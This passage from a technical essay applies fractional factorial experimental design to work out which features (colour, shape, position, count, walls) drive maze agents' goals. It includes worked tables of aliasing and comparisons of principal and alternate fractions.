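The yellow gem and the red line differ only in the green channel and in shape. The colour effect in the original test is therefore an effect of the green channel, and an agent that finds its goal through the red channel sees two equally bright objects. If the line is green, the objects differ in the red channel instead of the green. The researchers suggest that agents that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel preferred the green line, and agents that used the red channel preferred the gem.

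To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, because the textures in the original mazes were not spread evenly over the three channels. The results for red and green lines then looked much more alike. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference explained 56% of the variance in the second, less than the researchers had expected.

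The choice of channel probably isn't the whole explanation. A green line and a yellow gem would be equally bright to an agent that used only the green channel, so it should have no preference between them. The agents that preferred the line presumably also responded to its shape, or to something correlated with its shape.

Another result is harder to explain. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible in only one channel, and expected no misgeneralisation. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each object. Throughout training, the reward had also coincided with the absence of green, so some agents may have learned to avoid green. Other tests provide some evidence for this. Given a red line and a green or blue one, some agents chose the red line more than 80% of the time, so they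 stepped on the other line less often than an agent would by accident.

### Objects the agent can't see

The original line was also less visible than the original gem. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined a sample of 100 levels and found that the line had vanished completely from about half of the small images, and the gem from about 20%.

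Visibility is therefore aliased with shape. Suppose an agent accepts either feature equally, goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random when it sees both or neither. It would reach the gem more often than the line by the difference in visibility, 80% − 50% = 30 percentage points, and so would appear to prefer the gem by 65% to 35%. This is too small a preference to account for the 89% originally observed. An agent that followed colour whenever it could see the gem, and otherwise found the two objects equally often, would come close, reaching the gem in 90% of episodes. Neither calculation includes accidental contact.

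The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels. The simplified mazes removed all of these differences, and the first agent trained in them still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. So visibility didn't create the preference, although it may have affected its strength.

Image researchers have found similar hidden features. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), the texture cues in cue-conflict images also preserved colour and pieces of the original outline, so an apparent choice between shape and texture may partly depend on colour.

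A defining relation contains only the features the tester listed, so it can't be used to detect any of this. Anything else that changes along with a listed feature is aliased with it, even in a full crossing. Looking at the images as the agent receives them would have revealed the vanishing lines. Using several minus values for the same feature also helps, as testing both green and blue lines showed that "not yellow" was more than one condition.

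### Differences between training seeds

The random seed alone can change what an agent prefers. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background and gave each 11 different choices between two objects. Only one of the 512, which they call Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) similarly reports large differences in shape bias between image networks that differed only in their seeds.

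More episodes with one agent therefore give a more precise estimate for that agent, but not for the training procedure that produced it. Testing many agents solves that problem, but pooling their responses can hide differences between them. If half of the agents follow only colour and half follow only shape, their average response is 1 for a yellow line, 0.5 for a yellow gem or a red line, and 0 for a red gem. The additive agent described earlier gives the same responses, although none of these agents is additive. To avoid this mistake, the tester has to calculate each agent's effects separately before averaging.

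## Three features in four test levels: a resolution III half-fraction

The yellow-line test used two of the four combinations of colour and shape. A tester who also suspects position has eight combinations to choose from. A half-fraction contains four of them and has resolution III at best.

For the agent that trained on a green disc in the upper right corner, the half with I = ABC contains these levels:

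| Test level (A, B, C) | What the agent meets |
|---|---|
| + + + | Green disc in the corner (the training cell) |
| + − − | Green square elsewhere |
| − + − | Blue disc elsewhere |
| − − + | Blue square in the corner |

Because A is aliased with BC, B with AC and C with AB, the half-fraction estimates A + BC for colour, B + AC for shape and C + AB for position. Even the average response includes half of the three-feature interaction.

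NIST's handbook page *Confounding (also called aliasing)* works through this design under the assumption that AB is small compared with C. Pashley and Bind use the same four runs as an example and warn that such an assumption may be unrealistic when main effects are aliased with low-order interactions. The assumption is false if the agent has a conjunctive goal.

### Four conjunctions, one set of responses

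The next table gives the responses of perfect agents with different goals, followed by the three estimates.

| Goal | + + + | + − − | − + − | − − + | Colour | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour and shape | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Colour and position | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shape and position | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
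| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last four rows are identical because every level in this fraction except the training cell has two wrong features. A goal that requires two or more of the three features therefore requires at least one that is wrong, so the agent stays away.

For the green-disc agent, the 0.5 estimated for position comes entirely from an interaction. For the agent that needs all three features, it is the sum of a main effect of 0.25 and an interaction of 0.25. A tester who relies on effect hierarchy will report that both agents care about position, but only the second one does.

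A model with three main effects of 0.5 and no interactions reproduces all four responses exactly. But it predicts a response of −0.5 for a blue square outside the corner, which is impossible because the response is the fraction of episodes in which the agent goes to the object. From this prediction, the tester can tell that the model is missing at least one interaction, but not which one.

Looking at two features at a time makes the problem worse, because the data will seem to confirm whichever pair the tester suspected beforehand. The AST301 course notes *Two-Level Fractional Factorial Designs* state that a fraction of resolution R contains a full crossing of any R − 1 factors, which here means any two features. If the tester ignores position, the four levels fully cross colour and shape, and the responses 1, 0, 0, 0 are those of a perfect conjunction of the two. If the tester ignores colour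 instead, the same responses are those of a perfect conjunction of shape and position.

Four other goals that aren't simple conjunctions also give 1, 0, 0, 0. One is to reach anything with at least two of the three training features. The other three each require one particular feature and at least one of the remaining two. For example, the agent might pursue green objects that are discs or are in the corner.

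*Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs*, a reference page from the software company ReliaSoft, shows the same ambiguity in a worked example about cakes. A baker tests seven factors in eight runs, again at resolution III, and finds three large main effects. Because of the aliases, any two of the three factors could be active, with their interaction producing the third effect. The baker needs eight more runs, with all the signs reversed, to learn that the active effects are sugar, eggs and their interaction.

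Real industrial processes can behave this way too. *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box* describes an experiment on ball bearings with three factors: the heat treatment of the inner ring, the osculation of the outer ring (how closely its groove follows the ball) and the design of the cage that holds the balls. Bearing life rose fivefold when the engineers increased heat treatment and osculation together. The eight lifetimes appear on a slide in Stat-Ease's *The Magic of Multifactor Testing* (2022). Averaged over the two cages, they are 18 hours with heat treatment and osculation both low, 21 and 23 hours with only one of them high, and 106.5 hours with both high.

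These numbers are close to what a perfect conjunction would give. The main effects of osculation and heat treatment are about 45 and 43 hours, and their interaction is about 40. The cage's main effect is about 8 hours. If the engineers had made only the four runs with I = ABC, they would have credited the cage with 48 or 32.5 hours, depending on which cage they called plus. Most of either figure would have been the interaction between the other two factors.

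### The half without the training cell

Statisticians usually call the half with I = ABC the principal fraction and the half with I = −ABC the alternate fraction. In the alternate fraction, the estimates are A − BC, B − AC and C − AB. According to AST301, the choice of half doesn't matter in practice.

For the same five goals, it does matter:

| Goal | − − − | + + − | + − + | − + + | Colour | Shape | Position |
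|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour and shape | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Colour and position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shape and position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is now different. The agent that wants green discs goes to the green disc outside the corner and ignores everything else, including the green square and the blue disc in the corner.

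Position, the irrelevant feature, gets an estimated main effect of −0.5 for the green-disc agent, as if the agent avoided the corner. The estimate is C − AB, or 0 − 0.5. Most testers would not expect an agent to avoid the place where it always found its reward, so this mistake is easier to catch than the one in the principal fraction, where the spurious effect has the same sign and size as the real ones. If restoring a training feature never deters the agent, a negative C − AB must mean that colour and shape have a positive interaction larger than the main effect of position.

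The alternate fraction does better because it leaves out the training cell. The tester considers only goals that fit the training record, and these all predict that the agent will go to the green disc in the corner, so testing it there can't separate them. The principal fraction uses one of its four levels on that cell, and in the other three, every conjunction of two or more features predicts failure.

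*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* describes a standard procedure from learning theory in a 2019 appendix on monotone conjunctions. The learner starts by supposing that every feature is necessary, then strikes out a feature whenever a success occurs without it. The tester can't strike out any features after training, because every success there had all of them. The same is true in the principal fraction, where the green-disc agent succeeds only in the training cell. In the alternate fraction, the agent succeeds with a green disc outside the corner, so the tester can strike out position.

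Research on teaching leads to nearly the same levels. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (2012) considers a teacher who knows the conjunction and wants a learner to find it from examples. The teacher should show one positive example that has only the relevant features, then negative examples that each lack one relevant feature. For the goal "green and disc", these are a green disc outside the corner, a blue disc in the corner and a green square in the corner. All three are in the alternate fraction, and so are the corresponding examples for the other two pairs of features.

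Pashley and Bind discuss another way to use four runs, picking a separate set for each factor. For colour, the set would be + + +, + − −, − + + and − − −, which gives the estimate A + ABC. For perfect conjunctive agents, this estimate is positive when colour is part of the goal and zero otherwise. But shape and position always change together in these levels, so the tester cannot tell which of them matters. Choosing a set like this for each of the three features would use all eight levels.

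### Either-or goals

For agents with either-or goals, the two halves trade places.

| Goal | Principal: + + +, + − −, − + −, − − + | Alternate: − − −, + + −, + − +, − + + |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or shape | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Colour or position | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Shape or position | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Any of the three | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

In the alternate fraction, three of the objects have two correct features each, enough to satisfy any of these goals, and the fourth has none. The tester sees three equal main effects of 0.5, one of which may again be spurious. In the principal fraction, three objects have exactly one correct feature. An agent that accepts colour or shape goes to the green square and the blue disc but not to the blue square in the corner, and the estimated main effect of position is −0.5.

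Swapping plus with minus and success with failure turns every conjunction into an either-or goal. With three features, it also turns one half-fraction into the other, which is why the tables mirror each other. The choice of half therefore depends on which kind of goal the tester suspects. A tester with no opinion can't choose safely with only four levels, although running the remaining half later would settle it.

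### Why the alternate half separates every conjunction

The result for conjunctions holds for any number of features. If we keep the levels in which the product of all the signs is minus, we keep those with an odd number of wrong features, which include every level with exactly one wrong feature.

If two conjunctive goals differ, counting a single feature as a conjunction of one, then at least one feature belongs to one goal but not the other. In the level where only that feature is wrong, the agent that needs it stays away, while the other agent goes to the object because every feature it needs is right. The fraction therefore includes a level where the two agents respond differently, which completes the proof.

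With two features, the rule gives the yellow gem, which has only the training colour, and the red line, which has only the training shape, provided the tester puts them in separate mazes.

The proof also shows how to read the results without estimating any effects. A feature belongs to the goal if the agent stays away when only that feature is wrong. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* describes the same method for a learner that can choose its own examples. The learner starts with every feature present, which always succeeds, and switches off one feature at a time.

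The half-fraction is therefore larger than necessary if the tester is sure that the goal is a conjunction. Three levels are then enough for three features, while the half-fraction uses four. For five features, five levels are enough, while the half-fraction uses sixteen. With three features, the extra level is the blue square outside the corner. No agent with a conjunctive goal pursues it, so it shows how often the agent runs into an object by accident.

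Choosing levels at random would be a poor substitute, because a random combination satisfies a conjunction of m features with probability 1 in 2^m, or about one in a thousand for ten features. The 2019 paper proves a related result for two conjunctions that share no features. If they are long enough relative to the total number of features, a random sample of moderate size has at least an even chance of containing no example that satisfies either. All the responses would then be zero under both goals.

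Software testers face a similar problem when a program fails only under a combination of settings. *Finding minimum locating arrays using a CSP solver* (Konishi, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a printer that has four settings with two values each. Five tests are enough to try every pair of values at least once. But if only the third test fails, any of three pairs could be the cause, because none of them appears in a test that passed. Telling two pairs apart requires a test that includes one without the other. A locating array is a set of tests that tries every pair and can tell any two apart. The smallest one for the printer has seven tests.

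The principal fraction has the same defect as the five printer tests. Each pair of training values (green with disc, green with corner, disc with corner) appears only in the training cell.

The alternate fraction isn't a locating array either. If the agent responds only to the green disc outside the corner, its goal could also be green things outside the corner. The agent's tester can rule out that goal because an agent with it would have failed in training. The software tester has no training record to rely on and must allow for every combination of values, which is partly why the printer needs more tests.

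### Where the proof stops

The proof covers only comparisons between conjunctions. In the alternate fraction, an agent that follows colour alone gives the responses 0, 1, 1, 0. An agent that wants a green object with at least one other training feature gives the same responses, because both green objects in the fraction have another training feature. Only a green object with both other features wrong would separate the two agents, and that level is in the principal fraction.

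It also assumes that every response is exactly 0 or 1. Some pairs of conjunctions, such as "colour and shape" and "all three", differ in only one level, the one with the green disc outside the corner. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) deals with unreliable results by requiring any two candidate explanations to differ in at least a chosen number of tests. The alternate fraction meets this requirement only when that number is one.

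With a hundred episodes per level, chance alone will rarely make a response of 0.9 look like 0.1. A fault that affects the whole level is more worrying, because more episodes won't remove it. For example, the square might be harder to see than the disc, so a second minus value for shape, perhaps a triangle, is useful here too.

Intermediate responses are harder to interpret. Brown and Young used Elo scores, as in chess, to rate how strongly each colour and shape drives an agent's behaviour, and the scores varied by degrees. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the lowest average, and agents trained on black goals generalised by shape instead. An agent might therefore reach the green disc outside the corner in 50% of episodes. It may pursue green discs but also be drawn somewhat to the corner, or it may have trouble finding objects anywhere else.

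The tester can't check from four levels whether the model is right, because the average and the three estimates always reproduce the four responses exactly. That leaves no degrees of freedom to reveal a bad fit. ReliaSoft notes that a fraction with one observation per run also leaves none for estimating the error. Repeating episodes solves that second problem by showing how much the response varies within a level, but it doesn't add a fifth level for checking the model's predictions.

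The responses 0, 0, 0, 0 are the hardest to interpret because they fit both an agent that needs all three features and an agent that can no longer find its way to anything. As with the yellow line, adding the training cell to the test would check for the second case. If the agent fails there too, either it has lost its ability or the test has changed something the tester didn't list.

An agent that wants green discs but can only navigate to the corner would also give four zeros, and it would still pass the check in the training cell. Recordings of the episodes may help identify such an agent. An agent that crosses the maze easily and walks past a green disc has probably seen it and doesn't want it, whereas one that keeps getting stuck against the same wall may want the disc and be unable to reach it.

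## Colour, shape, position and count in eight test levels: a resolution IV half-fraction

Adding count to colour, shape and position doubles the full crossing to sixteen levels. Eight of them are enough for resolution IV, which keeps main effects separate from two-feature interactions. The green-disc agent, which seemed to care about position when tested on four levels, no longer seems to when tested on these eight. But an agent whose goal requires three features still seems to care about the fourth.

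### Two values for position and count

A tester can change an object's colour or shape by redrawing it. Position and count take more planning.

Position has one training value and many possible alternatives, so the result for "elsewhere" is an average over places that may not be alike. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested agents on 122 levels with the same walls and starting square but the cheese in a different place, and some agents reached the cheese in only some of these places. The tester should therefore use the same set of places in every level where C is minus, so that a difference between places isn't mistaken for an effect of colour or shape. The set should also leave out places on the way to the corner, where an agent heading for the corner would reach the object anyway.

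The best-known example for count is a maze with keys and chests. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had the reverse. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner.

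This doesn't show that the agent's goal depends on count. An agent that always wants keys would behave the same way, and it would score well in training because keys were scarce there. Reversing the ratio exposed the goal but didn't necessarily change it. The reversal also changes two counts at once. In the newer version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a maze has either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, so the number of keys is aliased with the number of chests. One advantage of that version is that the agent can open at most three chests in either kind of maze.

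In the eight-level test, the levels with D at minus might hold three copies of the object. The "corner" then has to be a small region instead of one square, so that all three fit.

Three copies are also easier to hit by accident than one. If an indifferent agent hit each copy independently, with the 20% chance that Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured for one object, it would reach at least one in 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of episodes. Count would then have a main effect of −0.29 even though the agent had no preference. Langosco and colleagues measured accidental contact in CoinRun by making the coin invisible, and a tester could do the same here with one object and then with three.

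### Eight levels and seven estimates

The tester uses all eight combinations of colour, shape and position, and sets count by the generator D = ABC. The defining relation is I = ABCD, so every level has an even number of wrong features. The last three columns of the table show how three constructed agents respond, ignoring accidental contact.

| A, B, C, D | What the agent meets | Colour and shape | Colour, shape and position | Four main effects and AB |
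|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | One green disc in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| + + − − | Three green discs elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| + − + − | Three green squares in the corner | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| + − − + | One green square elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| − + + − | Three blue discs in the corner | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| − + − + | One blue disc elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| − − + + | One blue square in the corner | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
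| − − − − | Three blue squares elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

The first two agents have conjunctive goals. The third responds a little to every feature, with four main effects of 0.2, an interaction of 0.2 between colour and shape, and an average response of 0.45.

Multiplying each effect into I = ABCD gives its alias. The eight responses yield the average and seven estimates:

| What the estimate contains | Colour and shape | Colour, shape and position | Four main effects and AB |
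|---|---|---|---|
| A + BCD | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| B + ACD | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| C + ABD | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| D + ABC | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| AB + CD | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| AC + BD | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| AD + BC | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, derive the same alias pairs as biases in the estimated coefficients. If an analyst fits a model without three-factor interactions, the expected estimate of the fourth factor's coefficient is its true value plus the coefficient of the interaction among the other three. The choice of design determines which interaction biases which estimate, but not how large that interaction is.

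### Splitting a shared estimate by heredity

For the agent that wants green discs, the main-effect estimates are all correct. Colour and shape each have an effect of 0.5, and position and count have no effect. Only the estimate of 0.5 for AB + CD is ambiguous.

By the heredity principle, the aliased effect belongs to AB rather than CD. Position and count both have an estimated main effect of zero, so CD fails both the strict and weak forms of the principle. In the filtration experiment, by contrast, weak heredity allowed both candidate interactions.

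Eight levels also let the tester check whether the main effects alone explain the responses, which four levels couldn't do. As Rocke notes for a chemical experiment with the same design, a model with only the four main effects leaves three degrees of freedom for error. Here such a model would predict 0.75 for the green disc in the corner and −0.25 for the blue squares elsewhere, but the responses are 1 and 0, so the tester can see that the model is missing something.

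Woods and Lewis report evidence, mostly from industrial experiments, that the strict form of heredity may fail in practice. Even when it holds, the tester has to apply it to estimates that are sums of aliased effects. Suppose an agent goes to green discs anywhere and also to any green object that is alone in the corner. Its eight responses are the same as those of the green-disc agent, because the level that would separate the two, a single green square in the corner, is in the other half. In a full crossing, position and count would each have a main effect of 0.125, and their interaction would also be 0.125. In the half-fraction, three-feature interactions of −0.125 cancel both main effects. Heredity holds for this agent, but the tester would apply it to two main-effect estimates that are zero only because of this cancellation.

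Part of the conclusion holds without heredity, provided that the agent either always or never goes to the object in a given level and that restoring a training feature never turns it away. Its success with three green discs outside the corner then shows that green colour and disc shape are enough together, whatever the position and count. Only two of the eight untested levels remain undetermined, the single green square in the corner and the single blue disc in the corner, so the tester still doesn't know whether position and count together can make up for a changed colour or shape.

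### A false main effect of count

The agent that pursues a green disc in the corner, regardless of count, goes to the object only in the training cell, so all seven estimates are 0.25. Count has an estimated effect of 0.25 even though it does not affect the agent's behaviour. That estimate comes entirely from ABC, the interaction among colour, shape and position.

According to *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024), a resolution IV design can identify the main effects but not a model with all the two-factor interactions. Identifying the main effects requires the three-factor interactions to be negligible, and the ABC interaction is not negligible for this agent.

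Woods and Lewis define measures of how bad this error is. Sensitivity is the share of active variables that an experiment detects, and the false discovery rate is the share of selected variables that are inactive. For the agent with the three-feature goal, a tester who selects every feature with a main effect of 0.25 has a sensitivity of 100% and a false discovery rate of 25%. Woods and Lewis say that experimenters often care more about sensitivity, because nobody investigates a variable that the first experiment missed. That makes sense if a second experiment follows, but a tester who stops after eight levels will report a goal that is too narrow.

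An agent that needs all four features gives the same data. In its full crossing, all fifteen effects are 0.125, and each estimate in the fraction is the sum of two of them. With four features there are fifteen possible conjunctive goals, including the four that require a single feature:

| Features the goal requires | Goals | Different sets of responses |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 4 |
| Two | 6 | 6 |
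| Three | 4 | 1 |
| Four | 1 | (same as for three) |

The fraction therefore separates the fifteen goals into eleven groups. Ten contain one goal each, and the last contains the four three-feature conjunctions and the four-feature one. The fraction cannot separate these five because every level has an even number of wrong features, so only the training cell has more than two right ones. Any goal that requires three or more fails in all the other levels.

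Sixteen all-or-nothing goals produce seven equal estimates, again assuming that restoring a training feature never turns the agent away. One of them is to go to anything with at least three of the four training features. The tester has still learned that no two features are enough, whereas in the four-level fraction a goal requiring two features looked the same as one requiring three.

Seven equal estimates can also mislead an analyst who looks for effects that stand out. Rocke's slides include an experiment on the failure rate of roller bearings, with four factors in eight runs and I = ABCD. The main effects of cage design and the amount of grease were the same size as two of the interaction estimates, so Rocke concluded that neither factor had been shown to be active. An analyst who reasoned the same way here might conclude that the agent had no goal, because no estimate stands out. Repeated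 episodes prevent this mistake. With a hundred in each level, the standard error of each estimate is at most 0.035, so an estimate of 0.25 can't plausibly be noise.

Accidental contact can make the errors harder to notice. Suppose the agent always reaches its goal in the training cell, and in the other cells hits an object by accident in 20% of episodes when there is one object and 49% when there are three. The estimated effect of count is then (1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 − 0.49 = −0.09, and the tester may decide that count hardly matters. That would be right for an agent that requires only colour, shape and position but wrong for one that requires all four features, and the two agents still give the same responses in this test.

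### Four main effects and one interaction

The third agent in the table gives an estimate of 0.2 for AB + CD. Heredity can't show which interaction is responsible, because all four features have main effects and so both its strict and weak forms allow either one. An agent with the same main effects but with CD at 0.2 and AB at zero would give the same eight responses. The two agents would differ in the eight levels left out of the test. With a single green disc outside the corner, for example, the first would respond in 75% of episodes and the second in 55%.

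*Statistical testing procedure for the interaction effects of several controllable factors* (2007), which deals with experiments whose outcome takes only two values, states that when D = ABC, a model can include at most one interaction from each of the pairs AB and CD, AC and BD, and AD and BC. An episode also has two outcomes, since the agent either goes to the object or doesn't. A model with AB will fit the results as well as one with CD in its place.

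Statisticians generally hold that only new runs can separate such a pair. *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* disputes this, using a method that replaces a main effect and an interaction with a single conditional main effect. In its example, the eight runs of the filtration experiment with I = ABCD, the main effect D and the interaction BD are replaced with the effect of D when B is low, and the paper concludes that stirring (D) works only then.

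The Purdue University notes contain all sixteen runs, so that conclusion can be checked. In the full data, the main effect of stirring is 14.63 and its interaction with B is −0.38. Stirring therefore has an effect of about 15.0 when B is low and 14.25 when B is high, which is almost no difference. The large interaction was AC, the other member of the pair, so the shorter model was easier to interpret but led to the wrong conclusion. (The paper calls B the concentration of formaldehyde, but its list of significant effects matches the Purdue lettering, in which B is pressure.)

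For the third agent, the method would give no basis for choosing between AB and CD. The effect of colour on discs is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 if the interaction is AB, and the effect of position with a single object is also 0.4 if it is CD.

### Leaving one feature out of the product

A tester could instead use the same eight levels with I = ABC and cross count with the other three features. This means running the four levels from the three-feature test twice, once with a single object and once with three copies. The resolution falls to III because colour, shape and position are again aliased with two-feature interactions, but the main effect of count is aliased only with ABCD. The interactions of count with the other features, AD, BD and CD, are aliased only with three-feature interactions.

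*Fractional Factorial Experiments at Two Levels*, a set of lecture slides, calls a main effect or two-factor interaction "clear" if it is not aliased with any other main effect or two-factor interaction. By that definition, I = ABCD has four clear effects, all main effects, and I = ABC also has four, one main effect and three interactions. In the slides' larger example, with six factors in sixteen runs, a resolution IV design has six clear effects and a resolution III design has nine. The slides recommend counting clear effects to supplement the usual criteria for choosing a design. The Purdue notes compare two eight-run designs of these kinds and favour the one with higher resolution.

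I = ABC is the better choice when the tester mainly wants to know whether count matters. Each tested combination of colour, shape and position appears with both values of count, including the combination in which all three are right. If the goal is a conjunction that includes count, the agent goes to a single green disc in the corner but ignores three of them there. If the goal doesn't include count, the agent goes to the object in both levels. For the agent that requires colour, shape and position, the estimated main effect of count is now correctly zero. The drawback is that the green-disc agent again appears to care about position, with an estimate of 0.5.

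The feature left out of the product can be any of the four. Experimenters usually make this choice by assigning factors to the letters of a standard design. Here the letters keep their meanings and the product changes:

| Defining relation | Feature crossed freely | Clear interactions | Main effects and their two-feature aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = ABC | Count | AD, BD, CD | A = BC, B = AC, C = AB |
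| I = ABD | Position | AC, BC, CD | A = BD, B = AD, D = AB |
| I = ACD | Shape | AB, BC, BD | A = CD, C = AD, D = AC |
| I = BCD | Colour | AB, AC, AD | B = CD, C = BD, D = BC |

With I = ABCD, reassigning the letters to different features doesn't change which interactions are aliased. The product contains all four features, so each two-feature interaction shares an estimate with the interaction of the other two, as colour by shape does with position by count.

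A tester who suspects that the agent wants green discs should therefore leave colour or shape out of the defining word. With I = BCD, the estimate for colour by shape no longer includes CD. The agent with four main effects and AB gives 0.2 for that estimate and 0.2 for shape. An agent with the same main effects but CD instead of AB gives 0 for colour by shape and 0.4 for shape. The tester could still mistake this second agent for one that cares a great deal about shape, but would no longer conclude that it pursues a conjunction of colour and shape.

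Rocke describes a laboratory experiment in which chemists planned this way. They had five factors and eight runs, and they suspected an interaction between the concentration of one ingredient and the amount of solvent, so they kept the column for that interaction free and assigned the two remaining factors to other columns. The interaction's coefficient was 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4, compared with −2.3 and −2.8 for the two factors involved, so the data gave little support for an interaction.

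For conjunctive goals, the sign of the defining relation matters more than the length of the product. The next table shows how many different sets of responses the fifteen conjunctive goals produce in each design, and how many the fifteen either-or goals produce.

| Defining relation | Resolution | Conjunctive goals | Either-or goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = ABCD | IV | 11 | 11 |
| I = −ABCD | IV | 15 | 15 |
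| I = ABC | III | 9 | 14 |
| I = −ABC | III | 14 | 9 |

Even the resolution III half that leaves out the training cell separates more conjunctive goals than I = ABCD does. It confuses only "colour, shape and position" with "all four", because none of its levels has all three of those features right. With three features, the tester had to choose between a half that separated conjunctions and one that separated either-or goals, but with four, I = −ABCD separates all the goals within each family, because reversing all four signs of any level in that half gives another level in it.

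## Five features: a quarter-fraction in eight levels and a half-fraction in sixteen

A fifth feature raises the full crossing from 16 levels to 32. This feature can be anything else that stayed the same throughout training. In the examples below, the fifth feature, E, is the maze walls, which were grey in training and are brick when E is minus. Brick walls may make it harder for the agent to find its way, so the tester should first check that the agent can still reach an object in a brick maze.

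A tester with 32 levels to build may want to use only a quarter of them. With four features, a quarter-fraction would have four levels, which is too few for resolution III. The defining relation of a quarter-fraction contains three products, the third being the product of the other two, and resolution III requires each to have at least three letters. But any two different products of three or more letters chosen from A, B, C and D share at least two letters. Those letters cancel, so the third product has at most two.

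For example, ABC × ABD = CD. In the fraction with I = ABC = ABD = CD, a single object is always in the corner and three copies are always elsewhere, so running more episodes would not show whether the agent cares about position or count. Reversing the sign of CD still doesn't separate the two effects, because it gives an estimate of position minus count. The yellow-line test has the same problem. The default four-run designs in the statistics program Minitab allow at most three factors.

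With five letters, two three-letter products can share just one letter, as in ABD × ACE = BCDE. This gives resolution III in eight levels. Resolution IV is impossible because two different products of at least four letters share at least three, so multiplying them leaves at most two letters.

### The quarter-fraction with plus signs

The tester crosses colour, shape and position fully and sets the other two features by D = AB and E = AC. Minitab's *What is a defining relation in a two-level factorial design?* uses this fraction as its example. The eight responses give the average and seven estimates:

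| Estimate | Effects it contains |
|---|---|
| Colour | A + BD + CE + ABCDE |
| Shape | B + AD + CDE + ABCE |
| Position | C + AE + BDE + ABCD |
| Count | D + AB + BCE + ACDE |
| Walls | E + AC + BCD + ABDE |
| Shape by position | BC + DE + ABE + ACD |
| Shape by walls | BE + CD + ABC + ADE |

In the quarter-fraction, every main effect is aliased with at least one two-feature interaction, and every two-feature interaction is aliased with a main effect or another two-feature interaction. The textbook appendix *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* therefore lists no clear effects for this design.

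An agent that wants green discs goes to the object in two of the eight levels, the training cell and a brick maze with a single green disc outside the corner. Agents that want single green objects, single discs or single green discs go to the object in the same two levels. The signs of colour, shape and count multiply to plus in every level, so if two of these features match the training cell, the third does too.

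The next table shows how the four goals produce the same estimates. Each cell gives the main effect first and the two-feature interaction second. All other effects in these estimates are zero.

| Goal | Colour: A + BD | Shape: B + AD | Count: D + AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 + 0 | 0 + 0.5 |
| Colour and count | 0.5 + 0 | 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 |
| Shape and count | 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 + 0 |
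| Colour, shape and count | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.25 |

Heredity doesn't help here, because all three features appear to have main effects.

Colour, position and walls form another such group, because their product is also plus. Fourteen larger goals form a third, because under each of them the agent goes to the object only in the training cell. The 31 possible conjunctive goals, including the five that require a single feature, produce only 12 different sets of responses.

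### Reversing both generators

With D = −AB and E = −AC, the defining relation becomes I = −ABD = −ACE = BCDE. The third product keeps its plus sign because the two minus signs cancel. The training cell drops out, and the four goals that gave identical data before now differ:

| A, B, C, D, E | What the agent meets | Colour and shape | Colour and count | Shape and count | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
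| + + + − − | Three green discs in the corner, brick walls | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + + − − + | Three green discs elsewhere, grey walls | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + − + + − | One green square in the corner, brick walls | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| + − − + + | One green square elsewhere, grey walls | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| − + + + + | One blue disc in the corner, grey walls | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| − + − + − | One blue disc elsewhere, brick walls | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
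| − − + − + | Three blue squares in the corner, grey walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| − − − − − | Three blue squares elsewhere, brick walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

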